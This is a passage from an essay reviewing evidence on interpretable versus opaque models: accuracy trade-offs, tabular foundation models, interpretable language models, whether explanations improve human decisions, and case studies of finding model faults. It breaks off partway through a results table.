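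XNNTab shows how a model can be accurate and built from readable parts but still need long explanations. It nearly matches boosted trees on gestures, where the ordinary tree is far behind. It splits a neural network's internal signals into separate features, attaches a readable rule to as many of them as it can, and predicts with a weighted sum of the features. Understanding one gesture prediction means going through 32 active features on average, with about three conditions in each rule. For forest cover, there are 115. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, and each piece of it may be, but 115 rules are too many for Rudin's index card. They also acknowledge that some features have no rule.

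### How far does the Rashomon argument reach?

Crook and colleagues accept that interpretable models are often good enough. They disagree mainly with Rudin's suggestion that this is true in almost every domain.

Crook and colleagues base part of their case on what they call hidden patterns, which are complicated combinations of inputs that help to predict the answer. Rudin had argued that people can discover such patterns, turn them into named features and put the features into an interpretable model. Crook and colleagues reply that researchers spent decades trying to do this for images and language, and that deep networks then did far better by learning their own features from raw data. If simple models could use the same patterns, they argue, somebody would probably have managed it in those decades.

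They also think some features can't be written by hand. Almost everyone can recognise a chair, and people think about it in terms of legs, a seat and a back. The computer receives only the brightness of each pixel, and no one can write down what makes something a chair in those terms. Even if an engineer could define some of the necessary features, there might be far too many to define them all.

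This is strong evidence about what developers can do today, but it doesn't prove that the trade-off is *necessary*, as the trade-off claim says. It also does little to weaken Rudin's case about loans or reoffending, since she already agrees that neural networks perform better on images and language. Crook and colleagues add an explanation for that advantage that doesn't depend on noise.

They also object that Rudin gave no rigorous reason to believe that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. Rudin and colleagues have since partly supplied one for noisy tabular data. They cite proofs that noise leads to large Rashomon sets in specific cases, and the argument about balls shows why a large set contains simple models if the approximation assumption is true. Neither result covers every domain.

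Like Lipton, Crook and colleagues warn that a decision tree can grow too large to follow. XNNTab has a similar problem, with 115 active features. Anyone who claims that an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one should therefore report the interpretable model's size.

Last, Crook and colleagues point out that a good simple model may exist and still be hard to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in the cases people care about, as it was in the eight-second search on the FICO data. For messier problems, the time required may be a serious obstacle. Crook and colleagues therefore propose adding development time to the trade-off between performance and explainability. A team with a fixed number of hours may have to choose between the two, but with more hours it may be able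 to improve both. They add that a fair test would allow the same effort on each side. If a team spends six months crafting an interpretable model, it should be compared with an opaque model that another team has spent six months learning to explain.

### TabPFN and other tabular foundation models

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, because they can't. A new kind of network makes this claim easier to test. *Tabular foundation models* are large networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables so that they can make predictions from a new table. TabPFN, which Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025) describe as one of the earliest and most influential, is trained on synthetic tables. A lender would give it past loans with their outcomes, plus a new application, and it would predict the new loan's outcome without further training. It works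 best with up to about 10,000 rows.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with three versions of boosted trees and several conventional neural networks on 1,815 datasets. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single model. The result was much closer when each family was represented by its best score on each dataset, with TabPFN first on 34.5 percent of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9 percent and boosted trees on 31.6 percent. This second comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage, because it had one entry while the other families had several. But all the models ran with default or standard settings, and careful tuning might have changed the order. TabPFN did best on small datasets.

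Rudin would expect roughly this three-way near-tie if most of the datasets are noisy. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't sort the datasets by noise, and their percentages show how often each family won but not by how much. The margins could be a fraction of a point or ten points.

More importantly, they tested no interpretable model, and Billa and colleagues didn't include a foundation model, so neither benchmark can show whether TabPFN beats the best interpretable models. A lead over boosted trees can't show this either, because on some data, such as FICO's, an interpretable model also does at least as well as boosted trees. A useful experiment would compare TabPFN with explainable boosting machines and optimised trees on the same noisy datasets and report the margins.

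Tabular foundation models may also be less opaque than they look. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them, with accuracies between 0.854 and 0.864 on 49 datasets. The second version of TabPFN behaves much as if it took a vote among past cases, giving more weight to those it treats as similar to the new one. Replacing the model's output with that vote reduced accuracy from 0.854 to 0.804. TabICLv2, which has a different design, behaves as if it compared each new case with the average member of each class. Replacing its output with this rule reduced accuracy only from 0.864 to 0.854.

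A loan officer could understand the idea of a vote among similar borrowers, but she couldn't see why the network treats these particular borrowers as similar, since it learned that for itself. Biloš and colleagues say their rules reproduce the models' behaviour and aren't claims about the internal computation. The rules are still useful for predicting failures. For example, because TabPFN acts like a vote, a few wrong outcomes among the past cases it weighs most heavily can corrupt its predictions.

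### Building interpretability into language models

Rudin counts language among the problems without noise, but this isn't quite right for a model that predicts the next word, since the same opening can continue in many ways. The Rashomon argument fails here mainly because it also assumes that some class of simple models comes close to a good language model, and nobody knows of one. Researchers have instead tried to make the large models easier to understand.

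In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models while forcing most of the weights, the learned numbers that connect parts of the network, to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed, which is good evidence that the models relied on them.

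The comparison matches the models on prediction quality, so it doesn't show whether a sparse model needs more computation or more parameters to reach the same level. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes the sparse models as retaining only "some" language ability. It reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models, where one weight may take part in many unrelated circuits. But the dense model it used as a control, Pythia-70m, is tiny by current standards. A readable circuit for a simple task also falls far short of explaining why a model recommended refusing a loan.

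Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, makes much bolder claims. Its founders, Ismail and Adebayo, and their colleague Nguyen announced in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025) that they had reached that size "without sacrificing performance". Their model must pass each prediction through a layer of concepts people can understand, so a user can see which concepts led to a word. In February 2026 the company released a model of this size, whose performance it describes in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

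That would be impressive if correct, but all these results come from the developer, and "within range" could mean slightly worse. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. This is only a suspicion, but someone outside the company could test it by switching off a concept and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

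Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (June 2026) disputes the assumption that interpretability is a "tax" on capability, and reports that both improved as the company increased computing power about a thousandfold. But two things can improve together and still trade off against each other. If an opaque model's score rose from 60 to 80 as it grew, and an interpretable model's rose from 55 to 75, the interpretable model would still score five points lower at either size. To show that there is no tax, Guide Labs would have to compare its models with equally well-designed opaque ones trained on the same data with the same computing power.

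### The answer for different tasks

When the data is in a table and the outcome is noisy, as with loan defaults, reoffending and many hospital predictions, a good interpretable model will probably come within a few points of an opaque one, and often match it. Rudin and colleagues think interpretable models should be the default for such high-stakes decisions. The evidence supports starting with one, as long as the developer also checks the accuracy of an opaque model. The strongest reason for doubt is that tabular foundation models are new, and it isn't clear how far ahead of the best interpretable models they are.

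An understandable model can be much less accurate on tables whose labels follow a complicated rule with little noise. The gesture data is a reason not to assume that every table is like FICO's.

Opaque models are clearly ahead for images, speech and language, so a developer who insists on a model she can understand will have to accept much worse results. It is still unclear whether this trade-off is necessary, and the sparse models and Steerling-8B are early attempts to show that it isn't.

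Many systems combine several of these tasks, and a developer can choose a different kind of model for each. The lender could use an opaque network to read the income from a scanned payslip, because that task has one right answer, which an officer can easily check by looking at the page. It could then use a points score to predict repayment from that figure, so that its judgement of the applicant would be easy to explain.

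## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with AI?

An interpretable model can give a loan officer a faithful reason for every score, but the lender's decisions improve only if she uses those reasons well. Buijsman argues for explanations on the grounds that good decisions depend on the user as well as the model. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a system should be judged by its results, the standard used by philosophers such as London, and Durán and Jongsma, who see no need for explanations if a system is reliable enough. He then cites experiments in which accurate advice did not lead to better decisions.

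### Accurate advice and worse decisions

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants judged each review, saw the answer of an AI system that was 86 percent accurate, and could then change their own answer. They earned extra money for correct answers. According to Buijsman, the control group got 55.5 percent of its answers right before seeing the advice and 53.9 percent afterwards. When the system disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

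This stubbornness, which Buijsman blames for the result, can't fully explain it. Each review has only two possible answers, so when a participant and the system disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the system was right on 86 percent of the reviews and the participants on 55.5 percent, switching to the system's answer in a random 28 percent of the disagreements would have raised the participants' accuracy by about 8.5 points, to 64 percent. So they either switched mostly when the system was wrong or saw reviews on which it did much worse than 86 percent. The second possibility is realistic, because researchers often choose test cases on which the system makes many errors. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), another experiment with hotel reviews, the model was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews that participants saw, although a simple classifier gets about 87 percent of such reviews right.

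Relying too much on a system can also make decisions worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They judged the candidates' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from OECD test data. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had a perfect system, a good one (85 percent accurate) or a weaker one (75 percent), and knew which kind they had. Recruiters with better systems judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the weaker one. They also spent less time and effort, and were more likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker system's advice but did worse than novices when the advice was better.

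Dell'Acqua explains the danger with a small model of effort. A recruiter sees the system's signal and works out the probability that the candidate is good. She can decide on that basis or spend effort *C* examining the application herself, which Dell'Acqua assumes always gives the right answer. A right decision is worth 1, so checking is worth 1 − *C*, and she checks only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

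Suppose *C* is 0.10, and a weak system leaves her 80 percent sure about a candidate. Checking is worth 0.90 and trusting the system only 0.80, so she checks and gets the answer right. A better system might leave her 94 percent sure about the same candidate. She now trusts it, and in cases like this she is wrong 6 percent of the time. She has acted sensibly both times, but her decisions have become less accurate. Under these assumptions, she makes mistakes only when the system is neither useless nor perfect, because she always checks a useless system and never needs to check a perfect one.

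Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, report a similar pattern in seven clinical case studies, which they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much more accurate than its users, they corrected it less, and the two together were less likely to beat the AI alone.

Simple remedies don't reliably help. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019) that Buijsman cites, people agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate. He also cites a study of 758 management consultants, in which those who used GPT-4 on a business problem it handled badly gave answers 23 percent worse than those who worked without it. Answers were 29 percent worse among consultants who had brief training in using GPT-4 and 16 percent worse among those who used it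 without training.

These experiments show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the decisions people make with it, but not that explanations would help. Schemmer's study did have one encouraging result. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), showing some participants which features had mattered most to the system made them adopt correct advice more often without making them any less likely to override wrong advice.

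### What happened when researchers added explanations

Most experiments have been less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, put the gap at 0.23 standard deviations and report that the combination did better in only 30 percent of cases. This is a demanding comparison, since a doctor could improve greatly with an AI system and still be less accurate than the system alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding explanations did not make the combination better, on average, than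 the better of the two alone.

If the AI is far better than its users, they can hardly improve on it, whatever it explains. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used AI systems about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. In the review tasks, the groups had about 90 to 100 people who judged 50 reviews each, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data. People with AI advice did improve on both people and AI alone, but explanations added nothing to the improvement. They made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. (*Beyond AI advice* favours a different remedy, which is to collect the person's judgement and the AI's separately and then combine them.)

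A model that people can understand may have the same problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's features and weights, while others saw only its estimate. Those who saw the features and weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates for other flats, but they did not follow the model more closely. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual flat, participants who saw its features and weights were less able to notice and correct the mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded them.

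In a randomised study in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from descriptions of patients and their chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when it explained its output with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. Deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, and even if the heat maps did help, they did not prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

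Explanations may also be the wrong kind of information for deciding when to rely on a system. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan. It distinguishes the loss caused by relying on the AI too much or too little overall and the loss caused by failing to tell which cases the AI judges better than the person. Heat maps and a statement of the model's accuracy led to similar losses from over- or under-reliance, but participants who knew the accuracy were better at telling which cases the AI judged better. A heat map explains a prediction by showing which words influenced the model, but it doesn't show how often the model is right. A statement of accuracy provides that information and is also a form of transparency, although it doesn't explain the model's predictions.

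The experiments may also have understated how much explanations can help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's analysis and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that were told the correct answer after each case.

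Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. This pattern makes sense if people need to see some explanations turn out wrong before they can recognise a bad one. But the favourable estimate rests on 24 results, and no study varied feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. In lending, an officer may also wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake, and she never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

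### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations sometimes help and often don't because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Describing how the AI reached the answer isn't enough. For example, finding a way out of a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws its route, a person can quickly check whether it runs through a wall.

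Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 participants, they varied the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of using the explanation and the payment for a correct answer. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the AI's route. In hard mazes, explanations that were easy to check reduced overreliance. People also relied less on wrong advice when more money was at stake. The researchers suggest that explanations showed no benefit in some earlier experiments because they did not make the AI's answers much easier to check.

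In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter who was 94 percent sure skipped the check because it took 0.10 in effort. If an explanation cuts that effort to 0.04, checking is worth 0.96, compared with 0.94 for skipping it, so she checks again. But an explanation can also sound convincing and raise her confidence to 98 percent without giving her better grounds for it. She will then skip the check even though it takes less effort. The same explanation may both make checking easier and raise her confidence, so its effect on her decisions depends on which effect is stronger.

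Besides Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buijsman cites de Jong and colleagues (2025), who also found that people overrelied on the AI less and performed better overall when explanations were designed to make its answer easy to check. His third favourable study is by Spatola (2024). Participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some people only answers and gave others explanations as well. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, which helped them until the researchers made it less accurate. They then kept relying on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst. Explanations seem to have kept people more alert, a benefit that would not have shown up in a short experiment with a consistently good system.

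The view that explanations help by letting people check the AI's answer also explains much of the disappointing evidence. For example, highlighting the words that made a model call a hotel review fake does not let anyone confirm that it is fake. *Dissenting Explanations* used this task partly because such explanations offer no verifiable proof of the right answer.

This is less encouraging for the lender. A points score lets an officer check the arithmetic in seconds, but no explanation can prove that an applicant will repay, because that hasn't happened yet. The officer can check whether the score used the right facts and whether it missed something important. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, used by someone who knows that he has just broken his leg. Similarly, an officer might see that a score depends heavily on six months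 without income and know that the applicant was on parental leave. Such cases are fairly rare, however. Interpretable models tend to match opaque ones in tasks where chance plays a large part in the outcome, and explanations can do least to verify individual answers in those tasks.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, so its explanations may persuade people without helping them check whether the answer is right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) varied the explanations that 301 participants saw. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reports that longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered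 experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People were less likely to follow a wrong answer when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. GPT-4 supplied a verdict, with or without written reasons, and was right in 80 percent of cases. The reasons increased overreliance. When GPT-4 was wrong, professionally trained tutors made the wrong decision 75 percent of the time with reasons and 66 percent without, although each person saw only four wrong verdicts in a set of twenty. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, and no group was as accurate as GPT-4 alone. The reasons also added about five seconds to a judgement that had taken six or seven.

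In a 2026 trial, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate, and they measured where the gain came from. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of used cars, whether the prices in car advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and half the participants also saw its written explanation. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right in exactly 75 percent of cases. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points.

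People made these gains by agreeing with the AI more often. They followed 74.6 percent of its correct advice with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They overruled 37.7 percent of its wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, explanations would have raised the share of wrong advice they overruled only to about 44 percent, which rules out a large benefit. Even in the best group, 66.9 percent of decisions were right, so participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice. An explanation that mainly persuades people to agree will improve their decisions whenever the AI is better than they are, but it won't help them catch the AI's mistakes.

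The same trial shows how people can misread extra transparency. Some participants also saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the two disagreed, people behaved much as if they hadn't seen the disagreement.

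Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, come closest to separating checking from persuasion. They built a fact-checking system at Google DeepMind that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score, then showed different parts of its output to different groups of people. On 280 sentences where the system had low confidence, it was right only about 60 percent of the time, while people without help were right 69.3 percent of the time. People who saw the search results and quotations, but not the reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time, a significant improvement. None of the versions that showed more of the output helped significantly.

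| Group | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: advice only | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues: advice and explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Jain and colleagues: no AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

The quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on the sentences the AI had got right, reaching about 86 percent, but significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

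The benefit of the quotations didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy across the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer helped significantly with the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. The account based on checking would predict this if practice had made the task easier, so that the assistant saved people less work.

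*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation that fits the same pattern. Participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the AI less. The relationship with explanations was weak, and people who already trusted the AI may have been more willing to read its explanations.

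Experts with a strong incentive to win can make better use of explanations. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' suggestions with reasons and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 5.5 percent of cases, they found the right answer after both the people and the AI had started with wrong ones. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question, which players can check, helped them drop wrong answers 12 percent more often. But the researchers didn't assign explanations at random, and the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted whether it was right.

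### Did the explanations fail, or did understanding?

Buijsman acknowledges that most experiments have found little or no benefit from explanations. But in several of them, the people who saw explanations were no better than anyone else at predicting what the system would do with new inputs. On most philosophical accounts, someone who grasps an explanation can predict better. He concludes that the explanations had not made the systems less opaque, so these studies show little about what would happen if people did understand the systems.

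This is a fair criticism of those experiments, and it can be tested because Buijsman measures understanding separately from the quality of decisions. If he counted something as an explanation only when it improved decisions, no result could count against him. But the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues passes his test. People who saw the two-feature model got better at predicting its outputs, so their understanding improved, but they got worse at catching its large mistakes.

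He could answer that predicting a model's output is a shallow kind of understanding, and that people also need to know when the model will be wrong. That is plausible, but it makes the claim less informative. Someone who knows when a system is wrong already has most of what she needs to rely on it appropriately, so it would be surprising if her decisions didn't improve. The claim is worth testing only if understanding means something less than that, and if researchers define it before they see the results.

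The favourable studies don't clearly support Buijsman's claim either. A person who traces a route through a maze learns whether the route works, but nothing about how the AI found it. The fact-checkers who read quotations learned about the sentence they were checking. In both cases, people made better decisions because they could check the answer, and an entirely opaque system could have supplied the route or the quotations. These results fit another part of Buijsman's argument better. When an AI is opaque, he would prefer that it support people without producing something close to the final decision, so that they can justify the decision without referring to how the AI works. The assistant that showed only evidence did roughly that.

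Buijsman adds that people explain themselves to one another when the stakes are high, and that this laborious habit probably survives because it improves joint decisions. That may be so, but the habit could also survive because giving reasons helps people win others over. An explanation works as persuasion when it makes people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones.

To test the claim that understanding an AI system helps people make better decisions with it, an experiment would assign explanations at random and first confirm, with new cases, that they had improved people's understanding. It would include enough of the system's errors to measure how many of them people catch, and would give participants practice and feedback. If understanding improved but people caught no more errors, or lost as much by overruling correct outputs as they gained by catching errors, the claim would be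 false for that task. It could still be true for other tasks. Repeated failures across different tasks would largely refute the general claim, unless its defenders could specify in advance when understanding helps.

A lender could run this experiment on old loans, because it already knows who repaid. One group of officers would see only the score, another would also see how often the model had been right about similar applicants, and a third would see the reasons for the score. The second group matters because a track record is easy to provide and may help as much as the reasons do. Each group would need to see about 290 of the model's errors for the lender to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent in the share of errors that officers catch. If the model is wrong 13 percent of the time, each group would need about 2,200 applications, or 22 officers judging 100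 each. The lender would need more if the officers differ a lot in skill.

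## Does transparency help find and correct a system's errors?

Transparency could improve a lender's decisions even if it did nothing for the loan officer, because it could help a developer find out why a score was wrong. That can help every later applicant, while an officer who catches a wrong score helps only one.

Developers usually get test records by splitting one collection at random, so a flaw in the collection ends up in both the training and test records. Suppose one of the lender's branches had marked all its defaulters as having repaid. The model would learn to predict that this branch's customers will repay, and those predictions would match the branch's test records. A high score shows that the model can predict more records of the same kind, including their mistakes.

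### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, according to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

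The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule predicted that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The project's doctors thought this was probably a real pattern. Hospitals often sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that asthmatics probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might deny asthmatics the treatment that had kept their risk low.

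Testing on the project's own records couldn't expose this problem, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same care. A corrected model would even score worse on this test. Suppose 5 percent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it (both numbers are invented). A model that predicts 5 percent has an average squared error of 0.0475 on these patients. A model that predicts 20 percent, the risk the admitting doctor needs to know, has an error of 0.07.

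The team chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight on asthma. They also knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatics, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy lowers the risk.

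Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, to train a generalised additive model with a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was easy to see, and an expert could delete or redraw that term. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team hadn't noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these too.

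These later findings count against the compromise of looking for faults in a readable model and then deploying an opaque one. The old rules had shown the problem with asthma but not the one with chest pain. Caruana believes the networks had learned both. That is likely, since both patterns were in the data, but no one had looked inside the networks to check.

He also warns that removing the suspect variables from the data doesn't solve the problem. One likely reason is that a retrained model can learn the same pattern from related facts in the records, such as wheezing. He recommends keeping the variables and editing what the model has learned from them. Whether to edit at all depends on the model's use. An insurer setting aside money for patients' care wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the treatment they normally get, so the unedited model is right for the insurer.

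Because each record has only 46 facts, a developer today could find the asthma pattern in an opaque model by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in every record and watching the predicted risk fall. She could test the other 45 facts the same way. This method would miss some combinations of facts, but it weakens the claim that only an interpretable model could have revealed the fault. An interpretable model can also be too large to check in full. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they examined only the six strongest terms for each of three patients.

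### Manhole fires in New York

A readable model can also help people find mistakes in the data. From 2007, Rudin worked on a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included electrical records from the 1880s and trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. The model ranked tens of thousands of manholes in Manhattan by risk. *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan* (Rudin et al., 2010) reports that the rankings were helping to prioritise repairs.

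*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that, on a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Changing the data brought larger gains. The researchers showed logistic regression models to a power company's engineers, whose comments, Rudin recalls, helped the team find faults in the dataset and refine the problem. The team corrected records and dropped false assumptions about how the data were generated. In the end, the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features.

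Rudin concludes that more interpretability can lead to more accuracy, the reverse of the usual trade-off. Comparisons on a fixed dataset can't show this effect, because no one can improve the data between one model and the next.

The case is good evidence that expert comments helped, but weaker evidence that experts needed an interpretable model to make them. Rudin calls the gains significant without giving a figure, and no second team tried the same process with an opaque model. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) also describes a tool that profiled individual manholes and helped the team remove outliers and features that only seemed to predict trouble. Engineers could have used such profiles to criticise an opaque model's ranking too, though they wouldn't have seen which features had produced it.

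### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 X-rays showing COVID-19 came from an online collection, many of them taken from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 X-rays without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore have classified every test image correctly just by telling the two collections apart.

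The networks did well on test images from these two collections, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then made heat maps (saliency maps), which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. They also trained a second kind of network to make X-rays from one group resemble those from the other. It changed the lungs, but also the markers and borders.

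To check these suspicions, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker that was more common in COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, although their position in the image has nothing to do with the disease.

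The drop in performance on the Spanish images was the first sign of a problem, and it could be measured without explaining how the network made its decisions. The saliency maps then helped by suggesting which features to test. DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on data from another hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one hospital. If more men than women in both places had COVID-19, for example, a network could gain accuracy by recognising men, and the second hospital's data wouldn't reveal the shortcut. They conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before any such system reaches patients.

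However, these methods can give false reassurance. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which another X-ray system's heat maps matched the areas radiologists considered important. Bassi and Attux still found a bias linked to the source of the images in their experiments.

### Faults that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to expect a shortcut because they knew where the images came from. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who didn't already suspect one. They planted faults using a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For the first, they added the tag to the training X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a network estimating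 age would learn to rely on it. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to that age group more than 85 percent of the time.

When the researchers already knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, heat maps highlighted it. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network had never learned to use it, which would raise a false alarm. The methods the researchers tested were much less effective for the blur. When the person checking the network had only ordinary images without the tag, the explanations did not reveal the fault. Three of the four heat-map methods did produce fairly different maps for sound and faulty networks on these images, but a developer normally has only one network and so can't make that comparison.

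Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend networks that identified dog breeds. The researchers warned some of them about possible faults. The median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
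|---|---|---|---|---|
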